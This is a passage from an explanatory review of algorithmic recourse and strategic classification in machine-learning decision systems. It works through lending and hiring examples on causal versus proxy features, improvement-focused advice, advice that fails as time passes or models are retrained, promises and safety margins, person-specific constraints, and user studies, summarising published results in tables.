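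They also prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that make people improve must have solved this causal problem along the way. The proof starts with a causal graph in which the links between variables are known but the directions of the arrows are not. It then imagines a tool that receives data about people and the cost of changing each feature. The tool returns a rule that leads people to improve a chosen outcome, or reports that no such rule exists. The argument runs as follows:

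1. Take two linked variables, *A* and *B*, and tell the tool that *B* is the outcome.
2. Set the costs so that changing *A* is free and changing anything else is never worthwhile.
3. If *A* causes *B*, some change in *A* raises *B* on average. A rule that rewards exactly this change leads to improvement, so the tool must return a rule.
4. If *B* causes *A*, no change in *A* can affect *B*, so the tool must report that no rule exists.
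5. Either answer reveals the direction of the arrow, and repeating the procedure for every link reveals all of them.

Observed data alone generally cannot determine these causal directions, as with salary and savings in the previous section, so no tool could do this job without further causal knowledge. Going from "*A* causes *B*" to "some change in *A* raises *B*" also requires an assumption. Miller and colleagues show that it holds in a broad class of models where the unexplained part of each variable is added to the explained part. They leave open the possibility of designing good incentives, since experiments can supply the missing knowledge.

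A tempting shortcut is to check whether a rule uses only causes of the outcome. Barocas and colleagues lean this way when they argue that preventing gaming requires features that belong to the causal mechanism itself. But a rule based entirely on a proxy can still lead people to improve. In an example from Miller and colleagues, put here in terms of a test, study raises skill and skill raises the score:

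$$\text{skill} = \text{study} + U_1, \qquad \text{score} = \text{skill} + U_2.$$

An employer looks only at the score. Suppose the effort of raising study by *a* and the score by *b* is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1.25\,a^2 - a\,b + b^2\right).$$

The middle term makes it easier to raise study and the score together than separately. Someone who weighs the gain in score against this effort will raise study by 0.5 and the score by 1.25. Skill also rises by 0.5, although the employer never looked at skill or study. If the effort were ½(*a*² + *b*²), so that combining them saved no effort, the same person would raise the score by 1 and not study. Whether a test encourages learning therefore depends on whether learning is among the easier ways to score well.

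*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) objects that the knowledge needed to sort features into causal and non-causal in advance is often unavailable. It proposes a model without this fixed division, in which the decision rule itself affects which changes count as manipulation. Anyone who uses the model no longer has to sort the features, but still has to make a causal assumption about how the outcome responds when people change them.

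### Advice that aims at improvement

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, propose searching for actions that change the outcome instead of the prediction. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. Cough drops suppress a symptom and so lower the predicted risk, but they do not affect whether the visitor is infected. Vaccination lowers the actual risk. Counterfactual explanations, and the causal recourse of the previous section, aim at acceptance, meaning a favourable prediction, so either may recommend the cough drops. Improvement-focused recourse instead solves

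$$\min_{a} \ \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(Y^{\text{post}} = 1 \mid do(a),\, x\big) \ge \bar{\gamma}.$$

Here *do*(*a*) means that the person takes action *a*, *x* is the person's record before the action, and *Y*ᵖᵒˢᵗ = 1 means a good outcome afterwards. The analyst chooses the required confidence γ̄. In a search for acceptance, *Ŷ* would replace *Y*. In the loan example, with γ̄ at 80%, the search would recommend paying off the debt rather than the telephone.

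Only causes of the outcome can change it, so the search can ignore all other features. Finding those causes requires a causal model that includes the outcome as well as the features. The method's other requirements are the same as those of causal recourse. It needs the full equations to tailor advice to one person, or the causal graph to base advice on similar people.

Someone who improves also wants to be accepted. Suppose the decision maker's predictions stay accurate after people have acted, so that the average prediction for a group equals its true chance of a good outcome, γ. Let η be the share the decision maker accepts and *t* the threshold. Predictions are at most 1 for the people accepted and at most *t* for the rest, so γ ≤ η + *t*(1 − η), which gives

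$$\eta \ \ge\ \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}.$$

With a 95% chance of a good outcome and a threshold of 50%, at least 90% of people are accepted. With a threshold of 80%, the guarantee falls to 75%.

The lender in the example breaks the condition because its predictions don't account for the steady job. One could avoid this problem by recommending only actions that lead to both improvement and acceptance. König and colleagues reject that approach because it would withhold real and possibly easier ways to improve just because the current model doesn't detect them. They would rather use the causal knowledge to build a better predictor.

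They tested the method on four simulated datasets, two of them modelled on real applications, with ten runs of 200 people on each. In one dataset, an employer predicts programming skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The two others shown here are abstract, with three features each. The figures for both causal methods are for the versions tailored to individuals, at a required confidence of 95%:

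| Dataset | Kind of advice | Improved | Accepted | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming skill | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 1.34 |
| | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 0.11 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| One feature is an effect of the outcome | Nearest counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 2.28 |
| | Causal recourse | 23% | 100% | 2.18 |
| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 3.32 |
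| All features are causes | Nearest counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 3.08 |
| | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 2.44 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 4.08 |

On the skill data, both methods that aim at acceptance recommended only that applicants polish their GitHub profiles, for example by adding more commits (saved changes to code). The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience. Even when every feature was a cause of the outcome, advice aimed at acceptance led to improvement only about half the time. The acceptance threshold in these tests was 50%, so a search for the easiest way to be accepted stops once a person has roughly an even chance of improvement.

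The costs depend on weights that König and colleagues chose, under which one unit of experience counts as much as 50,000 commits. Even this may overstate the effort of making commits, since König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) mention tools that generate them automatically in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They also warn that advice to make more commits can stop working once many people follow it and the employer refits the model. The success rates also assume correct causal knowledge, because the researchers wrote the equations behind the data and gave them to the method. With a wrong causal graph, improvement-focused advice could lead people to spend a long time on changes that don't help.

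Another option is to change the decision rule and leave people to respond to it. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* works this out for rules that weight and add features. If effort grows with the square of the change, the recommended action is

$$a^{*} = \frac{\kappa}{2}\, C^{-1} G_x\, w, \qquad \text{and it changes the outcome by } G_y^{\top} a^{*}.$$

The vector *w* holds the rule's weights, *C* describes the effort, and κ is larger when effort counts for less. *G*ₓ describes how actions change the features, and *G*ᵧ describes how they change the outcome. *G*ᵧ does not appear in the formula for *a*\*, so for given weights the recommendation is the same whether or not it helps anyone repay. A lender who knows *G*ᵧ can account for it when choosing the weights. In tests on real and partly simulated credit data, doing so reduced the incentive to manipulate features that have no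 effect on repayment.

### Whether refused people are owed the cheapest route

On the skill data, improvement-focused advice required about a hundred times as much effort as causal recourse. A refused applicant could fairly ask why she should have to do so much more. Recourse, as Ustun and colleagues define it, does not require the actual outcome to change, and they argue that people should have it in areas such as lending and hiring. They also point out that, despite the risk of gaming, American law requires lenders to give reasons, and credit bureaus offer simulators that show which actions raise a score. If having a telephone is enough for approval, withholding that fact mostly benefits applicants who can learn it from friends.

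The lender also chose to count telephones. Miller and colleagues note that the label "gaming" usually reflects the system operator's point of view, and they cite work arguing that people can legitimately try to control how a rule treats them. König and colleagues allow that gaming may be justified when a model is used for a morally questionable purpose.

These are good reasons for a lender to keep its word once it has told someone that getting a telephone will lead to approval. König and colleagues agree that an employer who gives such advice should honour it, even though the applicants remain unqualified. Giving the advice in the first place is harder to justify, because the lender does not bear the whole loss.

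Suppose a lender earns $200 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses $800 if she defaults. At an 80% chance of repayment the lender breaks even, because 0.8 × 200 = 0.2 × 800. At 60% it loses $200 per loan on average and would have to earn about $533 from each borrower who repays to break even. If the lender cannot tell who got a telephone just for the application, borrowers with steady jobs will pay part of the increase.

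The 40 in 100 who default suffer too, since they still owe the money and will find it harder to borrow again. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this harm, and suggest listing all the changes that would reverse a decision, then keeping only those also likely to change the outcome, which here is repayment. But the other 60 repay loans they would otherwise have been refused, and they would lose that chance if the list were filtered. Whether the risk is worthwhile depends on how much an applicant needs the loan and how badly a default would hurt her. She can judge this better than the lender, provided she knows that the telephone will not help her repay. A lender could therefore give her the full list and mark the changes that probably would help her repay.

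Removing telephones from the rule also has a drawback, because it makes the lender's predictions less accurate. If half of the applicants with $300 to spare have steady jobs, the lender could predict only a 70% chance of repayment for each of them, and it would refuse them all, including those with an 80% chance. König and colleagues make the same point about Covid symptoms, which are easy to hide but highly predictive. Asking for proof of a steady job would be better than either counting telephones or ignoring them.

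Applicants may themselves benefit when lenders anticipate gaming. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that people can be better off in the long run with an institution that anticipates gaming, even when they would gain more from gaming in the short term than they would lose from it in the long term.

### Advice to move house

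Suppose the lender also subtracts 10 points for a postcode where most residents are black, because past borrowers there had less family wealth to fall back on. An applicant from this postcode has a steady job, a telephone and $300 to spare each month. Her family could help her as much as most families elsewhere, so her true chance of repaying is 80%. The lender predicts 70% and refuses her. A search that treats race as immutable may still recommend a different postcode, since people can move.

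Moving would not make her more likely to repay. If her new rent is $100 higher, her true chance of repaying falls to 70%, the prediction stays at 70%, and the lender refuses her again. She would also be new to the district, and the legislative history that Barocas and colleagues quote lists "short residence in the area" as an example of a reason for refusal.

Improvement-focused advice doesn't help her either, because she already has the 80% chance the lender requires. Freeing up another $100 a month would get her the loan, but the lender would be holding her to a higher standard than equally reliable applicants elsewhere. The mistake is in the lender's prediction, so her best remedy is to contest the decision.

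König and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone is refused entry to an event because a model associates their country of origin with a high risk of Covid. They suggest giving that person an explanation for contesting the decision as well as advice on how to act. The explanation has to reflect how the model reached the decision, so it should name the country of origin, or the postcode in the lender's case. If the lender leaves the postcode out of its advice, the applicant may never learn that it counted against her. Ustun and colleagues add that a full list of changes can be evidence for contesting the model. If 15 of a person's 16 ways to reverse a decision are legally contestable, the model may be contestable too.

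Sometimes a move would help, for example by bringing someone closer to better-paid work, and it would then count as an improvement under König and colleagues' definition. A lender would still have good reason not to recommend it, because applicants in other districts can get credit without moving.

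## Actions take time and decision rules change

Finding a steady job or paying off a debt can take months. A counterfactual explanation compares an applicant's record with one that the lender would have approved on the same day. By the time she has made the suggested change, other entries in her record will have changed too, and the lender may be using a different rule.

### More income or more time in the job

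Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who could get credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in his job. If he would need six months of gruelling work to earn the raise, he may as well wait, since the extra time in his job would be enough. If he needs the money now and can start a better-paid job at once, income is the more useful feature for the explanation to name.

As in the earlier example, though, a new job would reset his time in employment. Suppose the lender gives 1 point for every $1,000 of income and 10 points for every year in the current job. The applicant is 5 points short and has been in his job for a year. He gains points just by staying, so the raise he needs shrinks every month. If he moves, he loses the 10 points for his year:

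| When he needs the loan | Raise he needs if he stays | Raise he needs if he changes jobs today |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| In three months | $2,500 | $12,500 |
| In six months | None | $10,000 |

A new job that paid only $5,000 more would delay the applicant's loan. He would start the job 10 points short and need a year to make them up, twice as long as if he stayed in his current job. The lender cannot tell which change suits him without knowing when he needs the money and how he could raise his income.

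The order of the steps can matter too. Suppose he plans to take a job that pays $10,000 more and to let six months pass. If he changes jobs first, he gains 10 points for income, loses 10 for time in his old job and gains 5 for six months in the new one, which is enough. If he waits six months and changes jobs just before he applies, those months earn him no points. His score is then the same as when he started, and the lender refuses him.

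### Features that change along the way

Age, time in a job and the length of a credit history all increase while a person works on changing something else. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, point out that nobody can go from a high-school diploma to a master's degree without getting older. A counterfactual that changes only the level of education therefore describes a record that the applicant will never have. If the decision model is complicated, she may be wrong to assume that the explanation will still hold when she is two years older, an example given in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026).

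People also rarely reach a target value exactly. Barocas and colleagues note that people usually approach it in small steps, and may stop short or go past it. This does little harm if every step in the recommended direction improves the score. Someone who stops short is closer to approval, and someone who overshoots has only wasted some effort. But a model might favour people with two to four years in their current job and not those with five or more. If a lender tells an applicant with 18 months in his job that six more would be enough, and he applies four years later, the lender will refuse him because he has now been there five and a half years.

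### When the world changes

The applicant with $25,000 in the bank needed a balance of $30,000. Suppose she sets aside $500 a month, but a rent increase takes $100 a month out of her account. After ten months she has saved the $5,000, but her balance is only $29,000. If she asks for new advice, the lender will tell her to save another $1,000. That takes two months, during which the higher rent costs her another $200, so she is still $200 short.

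She could have avoided these repeated shortfalls by planning for the rent from the start. If she sets aside *r* dollars a month and loses *g*, the total she has to set aside is

$$\frac{5{,}000}{1 - g/r} \qquad \text{for } g < r,$$

which is $6,250 here and takes twelve and a half months. If the rent increase takes $500 a month or more, she never gets there.

*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in general, keeping the decision rule fixed while people's features drift. Advice can then fail even if the lender never retrains its model. The best advice for a group of similar people today remains the best later if the population's features have no trend, but generally not if they do. Advice could be exact for one individual only if no chance events affected the future.

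They prove that no fixed safety margin is large enough for every trend and delay. But the trend in the proof is chosen after the margin is set, so a generous margin can still be enough when the trend is slow. Because a fixed margin can fail, they also propose a method that forecasts where a person's features are heading and looks for a change that works across the forecast.

They tested it on three datasets to which they had added trends, with equations estimated from the first 50 time steps. On the loan data, the share of recommendations that worked was as follows:

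| Time step | Six versions of methods that ignore time | Method with a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% to 92% | 82% |
| 60 | 39% to 65% | 89% |
| 70 | 42% to 66% | 84% |
| 100 | 7% to 39% | 72% |

All the versions that ignore time already included a safety margin. In this dataset, people could act on income and savings, and only income had a trend. The forecasting method recommended acting on income, while the others did not.

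The 72% is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points, so the forecasting method did very badly in some runs. On the other two datasets, one of the methods without a forecast did slightly better at step 100. On one of these datasets, about reoffending, the forecast had underestimated the trend. The researchers also created the trends themselves, because banks rarely publish records of repeat applications by the same people.

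A real lender would probably also retrain its model. If people with a given record used to repay 80% of the time and a recession lowers this to 70%, a lender that requires 80% will start refusing them. Ferrario and Loi call it an "unfortunate counterfactual event" when someone makes the recommended changes and a retrained model refuses them anyway. The new refusal may judge the risk accurately, but the applicant has still lost the time spent qualifying under the old rule.

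### When people follow the advice

The lender's own advice can also lead it to change its decision rule. In the telephone example from the previous section, past borrowers with $300 to spare each month and a telephone repaid 80% of the time because they had steady jobs. Suppose a hundred refused applicants with $300 to spare but no steady job now get telephones on the lender's advice. Their chance of repaying stays at 60%. If the lender refits its model on these people and a hundred of the earlier borrowers, it will find that people with $300 to spare and a telephone repay 70% of the time. It will then refuse all such applicants, including those with steady jobs who never asked for advice.

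Suppose the hundred applicants instead pay off a debt, which frees $200 a month and raises their chance of repaying to 80%. Earlier borrowers with $500 to spare and no telephone also repaid 80% of the time. The refitted model still predicts 80% for the applicants, and the lender approves them.

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if it survives this kind of refitting. More exactly, anyone whom the old model would accept after acting must also be accepted by the best model fitted to a mixture of old data and data from people who acted, whatever the proportions. They prove that this is guaranteed if

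$$A \perp L^{\text{post}} \mid X^{\text{post}},$$

where *A* is the recommended action, *X*ᵖᵒˢᵗ the person's record afterwards and *L*ᵖᵒˢᵗ the outcome afterwards, such as repayment. In words, once the lender knows someone's new record, learning what she was advised to do must not help it predict whether she will repay. This fails for the telephone, because a borrower who got one on the lender's advice is less likely to repay than one who already had it. It holds for the debt.

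When people act on a feature that does not cause the outcome, the feature becomes less predictive of the outcome, so the advice can stop working once the model is refitted. But advice to act on a real cause can fail too. In an example from König and colleagues, an employer looks at whether applicants have a degree and whether they are active on GitHub. An unrecorded trait, autonomy, also affects whether they are qualified. Everyone with a degree is active, and 55% of them are qualified. Among applicants without a degree, only the qualified are active, so the employer rejects the inactive ones, who tend to have low autonomy.

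Suppose these refused applicants all get degrees and become active, as people with degrees do. The degree helps some of them, but only 18% are now qualified. Their records look just like those of the earlier graduates. With one of them for every two earlier graduates, the share of qualified people with this record falls to about 43%. An employer that requires 50% will then refuse everyone who has it. (A search that used each applicant's full record and required at least an even chance of being qualified would not have recommended the degree.)

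König and colleagues prove that acting only on causes is safe under either of two conditions. One is that the unrecorded influences are drawn anew before the next decision, as when a patient's mood depends on the day's weather. The other is that they stay the same and the record is as informative about them after the action as before, for example because they are simply added in linear equations. Advice also remains valid if the model already fits the population that its own use produces, which Kehrenberg and colleagues call performative stability. Repeated refitting can produce this stability if people's responses change smoothly with the model, but that doesn't help someone who followed advice from an earlier round.

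The experiments covered five kinds of simulated equations and a college admissions example fitted to real data. A third of the data used for refitting came from people who had followed the advice. In the admissions example, acceptance among these people fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from nearest counterfactuals or from causal recourse aimed at acceptance. Acceptance rates did not change in any of the six settings when the advice aimed to improve the outcome itself.

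The study's design partly explains the size of this contrast. The study made it always easier to change an effect of the outcome than a cause, so the methods aimed at acceptance recommended changing effects. The researchers also assumed that everyone followed the advice. A lender whose advice reaches only a few applicants would see a much smaller shift, though applicants who only just reach the threshold could still lose out.

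### Treating the explanation as a promise

Wachter and colleagues suggest that decision makers "could contractually agree" to give a person the desired decision if she meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set period. Barocas and colleagues describe this as an argument that the law should treat counterfactuals as promises, but Wachter and colleagues proposed a voluntary contract. They also mention freezing the model for an individual, so that the decision maker judges her next application by the old rule.

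These two arrangements protect applicants against different risks. If the lender freezes the rule, retraining cannot hurt an applicant, but changes in the rest of the applicant's record still can. The man who takes a job paying $5,000 more would still lose the points for his old job. If the lender promises approval at a stated income, he gets the loan, unless the contract also requires him to stay in his job. If the promise has no such conditions, the lender carries nearly all of the risk.

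Ferrario and Loi object that this could ruin lenders in a downturn. The lender in the previous section broke even at an 80% chance of repayment. If a recession lowers that chance to 70%, the lender loses an average of $100 on each promise it keeps. A lender that expected such losses might stop giving counterfactual explanations, and no law in the United States requires it to give them.

Ferrario and Loi propose that lenders add the promised records to the training data, labelled with the promised decision, whenever they retrain. The new model would then tend to give the promised decisions, though it might not do so in every case. But nobody has yet seen whether people with these records repay. If a lender had wrongly promised loans to people who got telephones, adding their records would train the new model to approve them too.

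A more careful way to keep old promises is to choose among models that are about equally accurate. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, suggest that a lender train several such models and use the one that honours the most past advice. If a randomly chosen model would accept a particular person with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independently chosen models accepts her is

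$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With ten models, a 50% chance becomes 99.9%, but a 1% chance becomes only about 10%. This helps people near the threshold the most, and the lender loses almost no accuracy.

The formula covers one person at a time, while a lender normally uses one model for everyone. If no single model accepts two people who both followed their advice, the lender has to reject one of them. In tests on 36 datasets, choosing from 10 or 100 models increased the share of advice that worked, especially where about half had worked before, but some still failed. The method also cannot help if the world has changed so much that every accurate model would refuse the person.

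### Adding a safety margin

The safety margins described earlier can also protect an applicant if the decision rule changes. But she has to do the extra work, and she still bears the loss if the margin is too small. Turbal and colleagues prove that, for linear models, protection against a wider range of nearly equally accurate models always requires a larger change to the input values.

How well margins work depends on how the model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested six methods designed to produce counterfactuals that remain valid when the model changes, along with two ordinary methods, against eight kinds of change. The changes included retraining on a resampled dataset, adding data and using a different network design. On average, none of the eight altered more than about 5% of the models' decisions. But on home-equity credit data, only 52%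 of the counterfactuals from an ordinary search remained valid. Like a small error in a record, a slight shift in the model is enough to invalidate advice that only just reaches the threshold.

These are some of the results on the credit data, averaged over all eight kinds of change:

| Method | Counterfactuals that survived | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 52% | 0.44 |
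| APΔS, built for small shifts in a network's weights | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE, built on a sample of retrained models | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, moderate setting | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 1.37 |

Under RobX's strict setting, people must change about 40% more than under the moderate one, with no visible gain. APΔS gave advice that was more durable and easier to carry out than the ordinary search did, but on a breast cancer dataset only 59% of its counterfactuals remained valid, and only 11% did when the researchers retrained the network from a new random starting point. Lenders would therefore have to test a method on their own data and with their own way of retraining.

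The 100% figure applies only to the eight changes tested, none of which represented a recession or many people following the same advice. The benchmark also did not account for immutable features, causal links or the time people need to act. An applicant who made the larger change could still find that the rule had changed by more than the margin allowed.

Margins can burden some groups more than others. Ganesh and colleagues show that the safest targets are records shared by many people with good outcomes and few with bad ones, and these people often belong to the majority. In hiring, for example, a large margin may favour a formal degree over teaching oneself. In most of their datasets, settings that made advice more durable also widened the gap between groups in the burden of qualifying, which combines how often a group is refused with how much its members have to change. The gap sometimes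 kept growing after the advice had reached its maximum durability. Meeting a larger margin may also help an applicant with other lenders, whereas a promise binds only the lender that made it.

### Expiry dates and conditions

A lender could limit its risk by putting an expiry date on the promise. Ferrario and Loi also suggest stating in advance the conditions that would end it, such as a published economic index falling beyond a certain point. If a condition depends on confidential figures, an independent auditor should be able to check them. Once the date passes or a stated event occurs, the risk moves from the lender to the applicant.

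They go further and imagine a bank that expects to keep 90% of its promises in normal times and 70% in certain bad ones, and guarantees nothing in a crisis. An applicant could consider these figures before giving up a year of evenings for a second job. But neither she nor the bank can know beforehand whether she will be among the 10%, since the bank doesn't know which promises will become expensive. The promise is also weakest in a recession, when she may have the most trouble finding credit elsewhere.

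An expiry date is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. A one-year promise would cover the man who needs six more months in his job, and the lender would take on little risk because it can predict next year's defaults better than he can. Someone caring for a sick parent may need more than a year to make a change that others could make sooner. If the advice is to get a degree, few lenders would guarantee a decision several years ahead, so the applicant should treat the advice as a forecast and ask whether the degree would be worth having without the loan.

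## What a particular person is able to do, and at what cost

A lender tells a refused applicant that she would have been approved if she earned $10,000 more a year. An action set written for applicants in general allows this change, because people do find better-paid jobs and take on extra shifts. But this applicant has children, and nobody else can look after them while she works longer hours. The example comes from Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, who add that she might still be able to use less of her credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card. The lender has no data about her children, so it cannot find out which change suits her by searching its data.

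### Distance and effort

The nearest counterfactual depends on how a program scales the features, and most methods set the scale by how much each feature varies among people. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year of work might then count the same as $5,000 of income under one lender's data and $10,000 under a competitor's.

Suppose two lenders would each approve a man's loan if he had either $7,000 more income or one more year in his job. The first lender's scale treats $7,000 as equal to 1.4 years, so the extra year counts as the smaller change. The second lender's scale treats it as equal to 0.7 years, so the raise counts as the smaller change. The lenders give him opposite advice, although both would accept either change and neither knows whether his employer gives raises.

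The spread of a feature's values shows how much people differ, which is a poor guide to how much one person can change. A nurse's pay may hardly move for years, even in a city where incomes vary widely. Barocas and colleagues would prefer a scale based on how much money, effort or time a change would take for that person. They also warn that favouring easy changes could mislead an applicant. If a decision depended largely on race, an explanation that named only what is easy to change would hide this, and she might wrongly believe that the outcome had been under her control.

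Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles. For comparing models, they use

$$\mathrm{cost}(a; x) = \max_{j} \ \big| Q_j(x_j + a_j) - Q_j(x_j) \big|,$$

where *Q*ⱼ(*v*) is the share of the population whose value for feature *j* is at most *v*. If the cheapest change that works costs 0.25, the person has to move at least one feature by 25 percentiles. The units no longer matter, so it makes no difference whether a lender records income in dollars or thousands of dollars.

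By default, though, a shift of one percentile has the same cost in every feature. Suppose 60% of people have no telephone. Getting one moves a person from the 60th percentile to the 100th, a cost of 0.4. Moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile of income has a cost of only 0.1, so by this measure getting the telephone is four times as hard as getting the raise. An expert can correct this by stating how hard each feature is to change relative to the others. The total cost is also just the largest single shift, so changing five features by 20 percentiles each has the same cost as changing one by 20.

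For lists of options to give to applicants, Ustun and colleagues use a different function, which for increases comes to

$$\sum_j \log \frac{1 - Q_j(x_j)}{1 - Q_j(x_j + a_j)}.$$

Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile has a cost of log(0.50/0.45), or about 0.11, and moving from the 90th to the 95th has a cost of log(0.10/0.05), or about 0.69. This seems reasonable, since progress gets harder near the top. But both functions assign the same cost to everyone who makes the same change from the same starting point. If a salesman on commission and a nurse on a fixed pay scale earn the same salary, the formula gives them the same cost for a $5,000 raise.

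### How a lender's choices raise the cost

Percentile costs are more reliable for comparing two models than for judging one person's effort, because both models are compared on the same people and the same scale. Ustun and colleagues used them to study a problem with credit data in the United States. Young adults there often lack the credit history to qualify for loans, so few of them appear in the records that lenders learn from.

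One study trained a logistic regression on 112,500 people to predict who would get into financial difficulty within two years, and a second on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35. It set both models to approve only 10% of people. To be approved, the median refused young adult had to move some feature by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and at least 66 under the second. The difference was smaller in other age groups.

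The permitted changes and the cost function were the same for both models, so the young adults were no less able to act under the second. The lender demanded more of them because its model had been trained only on older people. Ordinary tuning can have a similar effect. In another credit dataset, with 30,000 people, adjusting a setting that makes a model use fewer features barely changed accuracy, but the median cost rose from 0.20 to 0.39 across the setting's range. A lender that checked for this could often choose a less demanding model with almost no loss of accuracy.

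### What a person cannot do and what a person finds hard

A cost function shared by all applicants cannot represent the applicant with the children, for whom longer hours are impossible, not just difficult. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde and colleagues (2026) distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints are the features that a particular person cannot act on but others can. Soft constraints describe how difficult the remaining changes are for that person and how far each can go. For example, someone might easily raise her income, but by no more than 10%, and be able to raise her savings by 50% with great difficulty.

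In the causal search from earlier, both the cost and the set of feasible actions now depend on the person *u*:

$$\min_{A} \ \mathrm{cost}_u(A; x_u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_u^{CF}) \neq h(x_u), \quad A \in \mathcal{F}_u \subseteq \mathcal{F}, \quad x_u^{CF} \in \mathcal{P}.$$

The record after the action, *x*ᵤ<sup>*CF*</sup>, must be in 𝒫, the set of plausible records. The set 𝓕 contains the actions people in general can take, and 𝓕ᵤ contains the actions this person can take.

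Budde and colleagues propose asking people before giving any advice, in one of three ways. People can sort the features into those they can and cannot change, they can also rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or they can score each feature on a scale. A program then has to turn the answers into costs. If *s* is a feature's rank, with 1 the easiest, its weight in the cost function is

$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min}) \left(\frac{s - 1}{s_{\max} - 1}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

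With four features and weights from 1 to 7, α = 1 gives weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7, while α = 2 gives about 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7. The person ranks the features and the analyst chooses α, so the ranking alone does not determine how much harder the second feature is to change than the first. Budde and colleagues accept that this method loses some information and that the weights only approximate real effort.

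They tested the approach on simulated loan applicants modelled on the German credit data. People in general could change four features: income, savings, the amount of the loan and its duration. Each applicant could change all four, or a random selection of three, two or one. An exact solver, which knew the true causal equations, searched for advice that would bring approval and also lead to a plausible record, meaning one at least as likely in the data as the applicant's current record. The researchers also trained a neural network to produce advice faster, which treated plausibility as desirable instead of compulsory:

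| Features each person could change | Exact solver: advice that worked and was plausible | Neural network: advice that worked | Neural network: plausible records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| Three | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| Two | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| One | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When each person could change only one feature, the exact solver found no advice for 78% of them. Many of these people could probably still have got the loan, since the network found working advice for 83.6%, but following it would usually have left them with an unusual record. A model's predictions are less trustworthy for records unlike those it learned from, though an applicant may not mind having such a record.

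The average cost of the exact solver's successful advice rose only from 0.057 to 0.077 as the choice narrowed from four features to one. Because that average leaves out everyone who received no working advice, an audit that reported only the average would miss most of the harm.

Soft constraints left fewer people without advice. When people ranked all four features and ruled none out, the exact solver still found advice for 95.9% of them. Without using the rankings, 61% of people were advised to change the feature they had ranked last. Using the rankings reduced this to between 39% and 49%, depending on α. This is a modest improvement if that feature is merely unpleasant to change, but if changing it is impossible, more than a third of the applicants received useless advice. Asking people only for a ranking is therefore not enough.

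Budde and colleagues had no representative data on what people can change, so they drew all the limits and rankings at random. The percentages show how quickly options can disappear as limits accumulate, but not how many limits real borrowers have. On records from real loan applicants, again with simulated limits, the network's success rate fell from 88% to 75% when randomly chosen features became unavailable.

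### Differences between groups

Limits on what people can do are unlikely to be random in real life. Budde and colleagues therefore simulated applicants who could each change only two features. Applicants with a "privileged" profile were more likely to be able to change their income and savings, and the others the amount and duration of the loan. The researchers assigned the privileged profile in three ways: at random, to the quarter with the highest incomes, or to 90% of white and 5% of non-white applicants.

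When everyone could change all four features, women already received costlier and less plausible advice than men. The gap widened even when profiles of what each person could change were assigned at random, and it widened more when the profile depended on income, which is correlated with gender in these data. Race was an artificial label in the simulation and did not influence any other feature, but a gap between white and non-white applicants appeared once race affected what people could change. Non-white women then received the costliest and least plausible advice.

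The researchers built in the unequal profiles, so the experiment is not evidence that real lenders' advice burdens people in these proportions. It does show that an audit could find equal costs for two groups only because the auditors assumed both groups could do the same things. An audit based on that assumption can still find differences. Ustun and colleagues trained a model on the German credit data without using gender as an input, and the cost of reversing a refusal still differed between men and women with the same outcomes and similar predicted risks.

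### Whether people prefer short distances

Upadhyay and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, which found that researchers had tested only 21% of them with users.

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested the assumption that people favour nearby counterfactuals. They recruited 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan and asked them to imagine borrowing a third of their annual income. Every participant submitted 16 facts, such as their job position and best English test score, and then received a refusal with five plans. Each plan highlighted the differences between the participant and someone else whose income was a third higher. Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how reasonable each plan was as an explanation for the refusal and how willing they were to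 carry it out.

Participants' ratings of the explanation were not significantly related to the number of features that changed or to the total size of the changes. Their willingness to act was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off. Distance could therefore identify the very easy plans, but beyond a certain point it no longer predicted which plans people were more willing to follow. Willingness also varied considerably between participants.

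The written comments help explain why a plan that is easy to follow can be unconvincing as an explanation. One participant, told to have a university degree instead of a junior-college one, replied "That's it?" Another, given a plan with ten changes, including a doctorate and two side jobs, found it fairly reasonable "because I realize how much I'm not enough". This participant had accepted a list of personal shortcomings that played no part in the refusal, since the hidden rule refused every loan above a quarter of the applicant's income and did not depend on doctorates or side jobs.

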